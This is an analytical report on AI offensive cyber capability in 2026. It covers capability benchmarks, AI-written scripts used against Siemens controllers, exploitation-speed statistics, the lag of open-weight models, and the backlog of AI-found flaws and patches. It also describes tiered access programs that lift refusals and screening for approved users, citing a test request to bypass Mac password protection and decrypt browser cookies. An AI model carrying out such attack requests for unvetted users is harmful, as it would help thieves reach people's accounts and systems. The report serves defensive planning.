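Irregular, the company behind the test environment in the Anthropic and Meta incidents, found a similar jump with different tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". On CyScenarioBench, where a model has to complete a whole attack, the average success rate rose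 from 27 to 59 percent. In June, Epoch AI had listed Mythos 5 at 36.7 percent on the same benchmark.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under its safety framework, the first of its models to receive that rating. According to OODA Loop, a model qualifies if it can independently develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or carry out an entire attack on a tough target given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. The NCSC goes further, titling its 2026 post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

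This part of the forecast has held up very well. Within about three months of the letter, models went from failing on a hardened network to succeeding every time. But these were laboratory tests with the models' safeguards off. Criminals can't simply rent GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, and after testing GLM-5.2, which was released in June, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months.

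### AI-written scripts and the water systems

On 19 August, eight days before the letter, US agencies warned that attackers were already using AI against industrial equipment. Their joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), concerns programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run pumps, valves and production lines. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, announced it with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency.

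The attackers look for Siemens controllers left reachable from the internet, especially those with outdated software or weak login settings. They use AI to write scripts from public information and disguise them as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change the controller's data. The agencies list water and wastewater, energy, chemicals, food and agriculture, manufacturing and commercial facilities as the six most targeted sectors. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) passed the warning on to water utilities, which share security information through the organization.

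The agencies call this "not a theoretical risk", but they judge the attackers are probably studying their targets and practicing so they can cause disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

The advisory is the best public evidence that attackers were using AI against critical infrastructure before the letter appeared. The agencies have no security product to sell, and they describe real attackers. But they don't name a group, give the number of affected sites or explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts.

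The agencies' evidence supports the word "widespread" better than "sophisticated". The attackers rely on known vulnerabilities and careless configuration, which any competent specialist in industrial systems could have exploited without AI. The agencies say that such specialists are scarce and that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs. If the agencies are right, more people will be able to threaten a water plant, even if the attacks remain simple.

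VPN Central's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs* describes an earlier joint warning, which the Environmental Protection Agency also signed, about attacks on another make of controller. Attackers linked to Iran had been targeting Rockwell Automation's controllers since at least March, causing disruption and financial loss. In some cases they falsified the data on the screens that operators use to monitor their equipment. The report does not attribute any of this to AI.

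Of the two campaigns against industrial controllers, only the one with no reported use of AI caused confirmed damage. This is a reason to be cautious about citing attacks on US water systems as proof that the letter's forecast has come true. Both campaigns depend on controllers exposed to the internet, a weakness that owners can fix now.

### Faster exploitation, few more intrusions

In a summary of its annual *Threat Hunting Report*, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) says that when attackers exploited a vulnerability with a public proof of concept in the first half of the year, 88 percent of the exploitation it observed took place within 48 hours of the proof of concept's release. But the report also found that intrusions rose by only about 4 percent in a year, after rising 27 percent the year before.

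The two figures are compatible because one measures speed and the other volume. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 proofs of concept in six months and attackers use 50 of them, 44 within two days. The speed figure would be 88 percent, which is a share of the 50 that attackers used, not of the 1,000 published. If attackers had used the same 50 more slowly, the percentage would have been lower, but they would have exploited the same number of flaws.

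Early exploitation also doesn't always lead to a break-in. In April, a researcher published a proof of concept for a Linux flaw, and CrowdStrike saw the exploit spread widely the next day. About 94 percent of the activity it recorded in the first 24 hours looked like testing of the published code. But it also found a group linked to Belarus using the flaw just over 20 hours after disclosure. A defender who needs a week to patch therefore has reason to worry, even if few of the attackers are serious.

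Many intruders don't need a software flaw. CrowdStrike reports that intrusions starting with a deceptive phone call doubled from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Monthly attempts at one kind of login fraud rose fifteenfold in six months. The overall total can stay nearly flat despite this growth if attackers are replacing older methods with these.

The 4 and 27 percent figures are also hard to compare. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that earlier editions of the report counted only intrusions in which a person was working at a keyboard, while this one also includes automated attacks. Adding a category would normally make growth look larger, unless CrowdStrike also recounted the previous year or left the new category out of this figure. The two numbers don't justify concluding that growth has slowed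 sharply, but they do make it hard to argue that intrusions had surged by the summer.

CrowdStrike's figures also cannot show that AI caused the speed. The company says the race to exploit new flaws "predates the emergence of frontier AI models", and it expects AI to shorten the time further. Attackers will also have more flaws to choose from. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) reports from the same study that published vulnerabilities rose by 62 percent in a year.

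According to the article's headline figure, AI agents set off 2.5 times as many of CrowdStrike's alerts as people did in the first quarter of 2026. These alerts were leads for analysts to check, and many came from agents that customers were using for their own work, so the figure doesn't show that AI carried out 2.5 times as many attacks as people did. The alerts do make it harder to spot an intruder among the legitimate activity.

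An earlier CrowdStrike figure seems closer to the forecast. In a February release, reprinted in KBI.Media's *2026 CrowdStrike Global Threat Report* (2026), the company said that "AI-enabled adversaries" had increased their operations by 89 percent in a year. The figure covers groups known to use AI, so it doesn't show that AI caused the increase. If an established gang starts using a chatbot, its operations may be added to the count without any new crime taking place. AI could be spreading quickly among existing attackers while the total number of attacks rises slowly, which would fit CrowdStrike's two reports reasonably well.

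CrowdStrike signed the letter and sells protection against these threats, so it has an interest in presenting the danger as urgent, and the title of its summary emphasizes the shrinking time for patching. The small rise in intrusions doesn't help its sales, which is some reason to trust that figure. But CrowdStrike mainly sees its own customers, who pay for good protection. A small utility without such a service could be having a worse year, and these figures wouldn't show it.

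There is even less evidence that attackers let AI run whole operations. The US defense contractor Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in the autumn of 2025, in which AI did nearly all the work. It adds that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had "reportedly" used autonomous tools against several government organizations in one Asian country. The word "sophisticated" in the forecast should refer to operations like these. But two campaigns in about a year, one of them known only from reports, are too few to establish a trend. Booz Allen also uses them to argue that the United States should speed up its work on AI for attack and defense, in which the company has a commercial interest.

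### Binance and the months since the letter

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and a hijacked AI tool.

The theft is weaker support for the signatories than its size and the use of an AI tool suggest, because the tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the victim's AI tool, rather than any AI the attacker had, and that the other steps needed no AI.

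Segal's argument doesn't rule out AI use. The thieves may have used AI for steps they could have done without it, and investigators often can't see what software an attacker used to write a message or plan a move. Still, patient deception of employees is an old method, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the thieves depended on a frontier model with exceptional hacking skills.

The theft does fit a pattern CrowdStrike had described in its August report. Attackers were increasingly targeting companies' AI systems to steal secrets, use the models at the owner's expense or exploit the trust other systems place in them. One group linked to North Korea had already used trusted AI environments to get into cryptocurrency companies. For a company like Binance, the danger grows with the number of AI tools it installs and the access it gives them, even if the attackers' own models don't improve.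 The signatories' advice on least privilege, which covers agents as well as people, addresses this danger more directly than their forecast does.

More recent figures are scarce. In *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, Jones (2026) reported on 2 December that researchers at Palo Alto Networks had warned that security teams will need structural changes to handle their workload. Rising demand for incident response may well reflect a rise in attacks, but it may also reflect more vulnerabilities to investigate or more executives who have read the warnings. Palo Alto Networks sells incident response services and signed the letter.

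CrowdStrike's latest annual figures end on 30 June, eight weeks before the letter appeared, so they cannot show whether a forecast about the following months was right. If the company keeps to its usual schedule, it will publish its first annual count that includes those months in the summer of 2027. By then, if the gap that AISI measured has not widened, anyone may be able to download an open-weight model about as capable as the ones that broke into Zero Energy.

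## Can defenders fix weaknesses faster than attackers use them?

The signatories expect attackers to get much better tools soon. Their optimism depends on defenders getting those tools first and using the head start well. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, a guide for companies from the week after the letter, expands on this reasoning and argues that defenders have two advantages: they can let AI agents read their own code, which outsiders often can't see, and they can use frontier models while attackers rely on open-weight ones.

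Written out in steps, the argument for the defenders' window has four premises:

1. Defenders get strong models before attackers do.
2. These models find old flaws and help to fix them.
3. The fixes reach the systems that people rely on.
4. All of this happens before attackers have equally strong models.

If all four are true, defenders can remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. If the fixes come late or never reach running systems, defenders will have a long list of known flaws and little extra protection.

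Suppose open-weight models trail the frontier by five months. In about five months, many more people will be able to find a flaw that only a frontier model can find today. Before then, defenders have to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write a patch and install it everywhere. Each new frontier model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, and defenders would have a new five-month window for those flaws.

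### How long the lead lasts

Some defenders got the strongest models first, as Anthropic's roughly 50 partners did with Claude Mythos Preview in April. How long such a lead lasts depends mostly on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

The most direct measurement comes from AISI's July paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared GLM-5.2, then the open-weight model best at hacking, with older closed models, which people can use only through the developer. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the closed models' lead had shrunk by about a third.

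The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would soon match the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A test later that month suggested that they had not yet done so. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models.

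The two institutes also asked Kimi K3 to build exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It never made the target run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious result. The best models did this for 20 of the flaws on average. But Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

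Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The company tried to limit the danger by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model still solved 81 percent of the tasks, against 33.3 percent for Kimi K3. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5 percent, so removing the material reduced the improvement over Kimi K3 by only about a sixth.

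It isn't surprising that so much of the skill survived, because a model that can repair a large program and work out why it crashes already has much of what it needs to write an exploit. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training across hundreds of areas, including many kinds of programming. Even if a developer leaves out texts about hacking, the model still has to be trained on programming to be a useful product.

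One company's restraint also does little if its rivals don't share it. On the same test, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, more than the model Moonshot had trimmed. Z.ai went further than Moonshot and delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Z.ai had rewarded the model in training for finding security flaws. Such a delay gives defenders more time, but they can't count on every developer to wait.

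More recent estimates of the lag measure general ability rather than hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months. It also cited Epoch AI's estimate of four months, based on a broad index of capabilities. Mozilla calculated that the task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the gap would keep shrinking.

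Raschka (2026) gives the shortest estimate of the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each new open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same general score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model is released, and none had been by 3 December, when it reached 93 days.

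| Estimate | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of the leading open model | About 3 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro may be further behind in hacking than in general ability, since Moonshot removed the attack material and says the model still trails the best closed ones. Raschka also counts only models the public can use, while some defenders get stronger ones earlier. Both points make the real lead somewhat longer than three months. A defender can reasonably plan on four months for a newly findable flaw, but probably not on a year.

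Defenders' head start hardly matters for the simplest weaknesses, because attackers can exploit them without a frontier model. In the spring, Anthropic's models got into real companies through weak passwords and similar lapses. Defenders have extra time only to fix flaws that weaker tools can't find.

### Found, confirmed and patched

Frontier models clearly find old flaws in large numbers. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Models also speed up the preparation for such searches. One search method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones make it crash. OpenAI reports that a model set up a fuzzing laboratory in less than a day, when a team would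 ordinarily need several weeks.

But a "found" flaw may be at any of several stages. A model first flags a possible flaw. Someone then has to confirm it, report it to the software's maintainers, and wait for a patch, which users still have to install. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for most of these stages in its search of open-source software, whose code is public and often written by volunteers. The figures below are from 2 November.

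| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Not counted |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the independent check. Some of these may be false alarms, and they mean that not every row is a subset of the one above it. Although the firms had confirmed more than 6,000 flaws, Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports after a review. Some of the other flaws were duplicates or problems that the maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic also says that many confirmed bugs were still waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them.

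Maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic reported, though many reports were recent. In May, when the program was weeks old, they had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws, or 14 percent. Anthropic said then that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only bugs that already had a patch, which would leave out the slowest cases.

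The trend is more worrying than the percentage because suspected flaws are accumulating much faster than patches. When Garrity (2026) examined the figures around the end of August for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Anthropic's models had flagged 26,153 suspected flaws and maintainers had patched 421. By 2 November there were 11,813 more suspected flaws and 208 more patches, or about 57 suspected flaws per patch. Many of these will turn out to be minor, duplicated or wrong. But even if only one in ten needed fixing, the backlog would have grown by almost five flaws for each one fixed.

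Critics have doubted whether the numbers mean much. After the May update, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic expected people to trust data they couldn't check. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Finders conventionally wait 90 days before publishing. Anthropic has since released details of many flaws whose waiting period had ended, so outsiders can now check a sample.

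Garrity checked the public list for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, and found only 202 fixed flaws, fewer than half the 421 that Anthropic claimed at the time. The list had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt that over 90 percent of the reviewed findings were real. That doubt goes a little too far. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that the company also withdraws an entry when somebody already knew about the flaw or when an edit creates a new entry, but the difference between 202 and 421 is harder to explain.

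Garrity's most useful finding is that Claude rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. An organization that can't fix every flaw has to choose which to fix first, and Claude's ratings are little help with that when nearly all of them are high or critical.

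### Who writes the patch?

Companies that control their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview while preparing version 150 of its Firefox browser. It had found less than a tenth as many in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic also reported in May that users of its Claude Security product had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the contrast with open-source software to the fact that these companies were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

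Patch the Planet is meant to bring some of that speed to open-source projects. OpenAI runs it with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers spend a week with a project, check what the models find, and write patches as well as reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs found in the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes. OpenAI's *Daybreak* later listed 858 issues in 41 projects. Maintainers had accepted patches for 143 of them, or 17 percent.

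Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists a larger tally of 2,055 issues in 72 projects. Trail of Bits had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted patches for 472, or 23 percent of the total. The other 1,376 issues still needed patches. The share of repaired issues had risen from the earlier tally, even though the total had more than doubled.

This is about twice the share in Anthropic's search, and practical help with patches may well be the reason. The comparison is imperfect, though, because maintainers can apply to join Patch the Planet, so they are probably more willing than average to deal with the results, and the two programs don't count exactly the same things. The maintainers Trail of Bits quotes on its own website praise the program, as one would expect, but one of them also wrote, "It will take us a while to get through them all."

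### Inside the Defense Factory

OpenAI's attempt to repair its own systems shows what a wealthy company can do. It mobilized more than 250 people for an emergency effort covering over 100 areas of its services, and then turned the work into a permanent operation that it calls the Defense Factory. The operation has five steps:

1. Agents list the company's systems and work out which code belongs to each.
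2. Other agents search the code for flaws and collect existing reports.
3. Agents try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the system.
4. They look for the team responsible for it.
5. They write a patch and test it. People review important changes and check that the fix works after installation.

The results show why the steps between finding and fixing a weakness take so much effort. Of the findings, 37 percent were duplicates, and OpenAI's agents could reproduce only 19.5 percent on a running system. The rest were not all false alarms, because some tests couldn't run properly. But without the reproduction check, engineers would have had to sort through far more reports. The false-positive rate after the check was 0.81 percent. Finding the right team for each report was also difficult at first, though teams eventually accepted 90.6 percent of the assignments.

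OpenAI's staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, before the system was ready and before they had a complete list of the company's systems. This supports the signatories' advice to start with the most dangerous weaknesses. But OpenAI does not say how many flaws it found, how many it fixed in total or how many remain, so outsiders can't tell whether it is reducing its backlog.

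Other companies have tried similar methods. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* describes how agents at Ramp, a financial technology company, found and patched about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing the changes. OpenAI also names Google as a company exploring the approach. OpenAI's researchers found two previously unknown flaws in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could combine to break out of one of its protective barriers. Google had fixed one of them by the time OpenAI described the case, and the other was still going through private disclosure.

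### From a released patch to an installed one

A patch protects a system only after it is installed. OpenAI's follow-up checks found that some patches its engineers had added to the code were not yet running on its machines. The playbook lists treating such a patch as finished work among the common problems, and recommends testing each fix again after installation. A small hospital has fewer resources than OpenAI and is likely to do worse at getting patches installed.

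The problem is greater for software built into other products. Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a software library that encrypts connections for billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge a certificate and make a fake bank website look genuine. The maintainers have patched it, but each manufacturer still has to include the new version in an update, and each device owner has to install that update. Many devices receive updates late or never. Anthropic's count of 629 patched flaws doesn't measure how many devices have the fixes, and the company warns that a patch may not be widely installed.

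Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Once someone publishes a proof of concept, attackers often use it within 48 hours, according to CrowdStrike. The months of lead from a frontier model help developers write patches, but users may have only days to install them.

AISI's longest estimate of the defenders' lead was seven months. Counted from the start of Project Glasswing on 7 April, that lead would have ended on 7 November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. Many of the others had been reported too recently for this to count as a failure. But defenders may already have lost their lead on the flaws that Mythos Preview found in its first weeks and that still have no patch.

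That depends on how good the new open-weight models are at finding such flaws. In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much stronger, but its hacking score comes from Moonshot's own test, and a high score for exploiting flaws doesn't prove that it is equally good at finding them. Defenders may have had more time than the dates suggest, because open-weight models took longer to match that particular jump.

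### An invented utility with 600 weaknesses

A hypothetical water utility has 600 serious weaknesses in its systems. Its staff can fix 20 a month, and they expect attackers to have much better tools in six months. By then, the staff will have fixed 120, and 480 will remain.

Even if a better model for finding flaws lists all 600 weaknesses on the first morning, the staff will still fix 20 a month. The list helps only if they use it to decide what to fix first. Suppose 100 of the weaknesses are much more dangerous than the rest, perhaps because an attacker could reach them from the internet and use them to stop a pump. If the staff start with those, they can fix all 100 in five months.

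| What the utility does | Weaknesses left after six months | Left among the 100 worst |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes 20 a month in random order | 480 | About 80 |
| Fixes 20 a month, worst first | 480 | None |
| Fixes 40 a month, worst first | 360 | None |

In the first two rows, defenders leave the same number of weaknesses unfixed, but the remaining danger is very different. Choosing well which weaknesses to fix first eliminates more of the 100 worst than doubling the speed of repair in random order, which would still leave about 60 of them. This is the strongest argument for the signatories' optimism, because it doesn't require defenders to fix everything in time.

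But the utility has to know which 100 are the worst. If a model rated the utility's 600 weaknesses as severely as Claude rated the open-source flaws, it would call about 549 of them high or critical. Even at the maintainers' lower rate, about 308 would qualify, more than the staff could fix in a year. OpenAI had the same problem at first, because its agents' severity labels were too broad and changed with the wording of their instructions. It improved the results by writing down the criteria and having people check samples. A utility would also need someone who knows which controller runs the main pump and which runs the car park lights.

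The example optimistically assumes that the staff have six months, when an open-weight model might catch up in three or four, and that nobody finds new weaknesses in the meantime. If a better model found 30 new ones every month, the staff would have 660 left after six months, more than they started with. The utility would still be a little safer if they had always fixed the worst ones first.

### Gallagher's objection

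The figure of 20 repairs a month may be optimistic for the machines that matter most. John Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells security for operational technology and internet-connected devices, accepted the letter's technical basis but rejected its hopeful conclusion. He told SiliconANGLE that in operational technology and critical infrastructure, "the current pace of remediation is glacial."

Most of the difficulty Gallagher describes comes after a flaw is found. Someone has to negotiate a time when the plant can stop, then coordinate the repair across all the devices and programs that depend on one another. If a machine doesn't start again afterward, the plant can lose a lot of money. An AI model can write the patch in an hour, but the plant may have to wait three months for its next planned shutdown to install it. Gallagher's company benefits if customers think such repairs are difficult,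 but the signatories also accept that some systems can't be patched without interrupting a service.

In the letter that OpenAI published, the signatories advise organizations to fix their highest-risk weaknesses first and put compensating controls around systems they can't patch. This is good advice for exposed equipment. The attackers in the August advisory were looking for Siemens controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. A utility can take such a controller off the internet without changing its software, though staff may then have to drive to the site to change a setting. In the invented utility, one such disconnection might make 50 weaknesses unreachable from the internet.

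But a compensating control leaves the flaw in place. An intruder who gets inside by deceiving an employee on the phone, an increasingly common method, may find the old controller as vulnerable as ever. A barrier around an unrepaired machine is weaker than the "lasting improvements in security" the signatories had promised.

OpenAI says that repairs don't always have to wait. After attacks on US water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities free use of its models and technical help. By its account, the teams reviewed code and settings, developed patches and confirmed that they worked while the water systems kept running. This is evidence against the strongest version of Gallagher's claim, since at least some repairs were possible without a shutdown. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems the teams repaired, how long the repairs took or whether any patches were for the controllers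 themselves.

The shortage of skilled workers may be harder to fix than the shortage of tools. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* says many of these organizations need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect. Staff can use a model to learn what a setting does in general, but a water utility also needs someone who knows how changing that setting will affect its water.

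### The cost of haste

Finding flaws faster also creates work that open-source maintainers didn't ask for. Anthropic reported in May that several maintainers were badly overstretched and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Trail of Bits described "a firehose of security findings" that maintainers have to sort into real vulnerabilities and plausible mistakes. A maintainer who worked with Patch the Planet said that other AI-generated reports were usually right that a bug existed but almost always wrong about the project's security model, meaning what the software is supposed to protect against.

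The large programs check their findings more carefully than most people who send in AI-generated reports, but they also add to maintainers' workload. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings, so some maintainers had presumably spent time on the same bug twice. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Slower reporting would ease the workload, but it would leave flaws unreported for longer while open-weight models improved. Giving maintainers more help with writing patches seems better than sending them more or fewer reports.

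Changing software in a hurry can also break things. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world.

CrowdStrike intended the update to help its software recognize new attack methods, not to fix a vulnerability. But the company sent it to all customers at once without first trying it on a small group, and a rushed patch could fail in the same way. A hospital that installs every patch on the first day has less time to learn that one is faulty.

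OpenAI had to undo 0.53 percent of the fixes from its own effort. At that rate, the hypothetical utility would have to undo about three of its 600 repairs. OpenAI tests its patches on copies of its systems before installing them, but few utilities have a copy of a pumping station to test on. An online service can also often go back to the previous version quickly.

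## Who gets the strongest defensive models, and who pays?

A head start in AI helps only the defenders who can use the model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each controlled who could use their strongest models for security work, and they gave access first to large companies, security firms and government agencies. Small utilities and local governments got their first large offer in September, when OpenAI pledged $1 billion to help them, mostly as credit for its own products.

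### Fifty partners or an application form

Anthropic was the stricter of the two. In April it said it had not released Claude Mythos Preview generally because of the model's "large increase in capabilities." Gizmodo's *‘Daybreak’* (2026) quoted this from the system card, the developer's description of the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic instead offered the model to roughly 50 partners through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits.

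There is a practical reason to start with big companies such as Apple and Cloudflare, which both take part. Enormous numbers of people use their software and services, so one repair can protect many of them. A hospital that depends on a small supplier's program benefits much less. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

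OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, had opened earlier, in February, with looser restrictions on access. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask for an invitation, according to the announcement as the forum user usefulposter quoted it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticized Anthropic for restricting Mythos. But on 30 April, OpenAI announced that it would offer its GPT-5.5 Cyber only to "critical cyber defenders" who applied, as AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026) records. In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a set of security products that now includes the trusted access program. Gizmodo found the launch much more welcoming than Anthropic's because any company could fill in a short form to request a scan of its software.

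By 3 September, OpenAI counted thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces". That is far more than the roughly 50 partners Glasswing had in April, although one organization may have several workspaces.

The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. Fried (2026) reported on 1 September, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, that OpenAI would soon release GPT-6 Astra broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full hacking ability. Both companies now sell the public a restricted version of a very capable model and reserve the full version for users they have chosen.

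### Applying for Daybreak

Individuals aged 18 or older can apply online for trusted access from OpenAI. In a company, any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Governments use a separate form.

OpenAI may ask what an organization does, how skilled its security staff are, who they are and what they plan to do with the model. It then considers the applicant's identity, trustworthiness and intended use, the risks, and its "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This last criterion probably favors a security firm with hundreds of customers over a town that protects only itself. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access.

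Successful applicants agree to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell their access or share it with customers. The extra abilities stay off until an administrator switches them on for particular people or projects.

OpenAI's models have two kinds of safeguard. A separate system screens requests about security and can block them before the model finishes its work. OpenAI also trains the models to decline some requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue lifts the screening for approved users of general-purpose models. Daybreak Red adds security models that OpenAI has trained to decline less often.

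The rules have changed since August as new models came out. The table gives the main ones from OpenAI's current help page.

| | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | – | Individuals, companies and governments | Organizations; individuals only by exception |
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching code | Analyzing malicious software, responding to incidents, checking patches | Authorized test attacks, vulnerability research |
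| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Usual refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Usual refusals | Usual refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access after a further approval |

The firm that makes the pump program in the earlier example can ask the public version of a model to look for the mistake that lets strangers in and to write a patch. If a utility finds a suspicious file on one of its computers, the firm could use Blue to have a model take the file apart. The firm would probably need Red if it wanted a model to build a complete attack and try it on a test pump, which it might do to make sure the patch holds.

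Blue does not reduce refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest of the models AISI tested on its hardened network, so independent researchers with Blue get fewer refusals only from less capable models. The rules for people who work alone have become stricter since August, when OpenAI still described both tiers as open to approved individuals.

### Permission more than skill

OpenAI compared the tiers on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login check or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 percent for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0 percent.

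In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. Cookies can keep a person logged in to a website, so a thief could use them to get into accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A security tester might need such a tool to show a company how exposed its laptops are, but a criminal could make the same request.

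These were the kinds of request that Red is meant for, so the 2 percent figure doesn't mean that Blue is useless for everyday work. For many tasks, Red's main benefit is that it is allowed to do them, and it isn't always the more capable model. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits on ExploitGym, but did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI thinks this was because Red's reports were sometimes too short.

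That permission can still save a lot of time. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber had completed a task in under a day after earlier models had failed at it over weeks of occasional attempts. SpecterOps is one of OpenAI's partners, and Atkinson gave no details of the task.

### How OpenAI watches approved users

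Approved accounts are attractive to thieves because anyone who takes one over also gets fewer refusals. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Organizations using GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from network addresses on an approved list.

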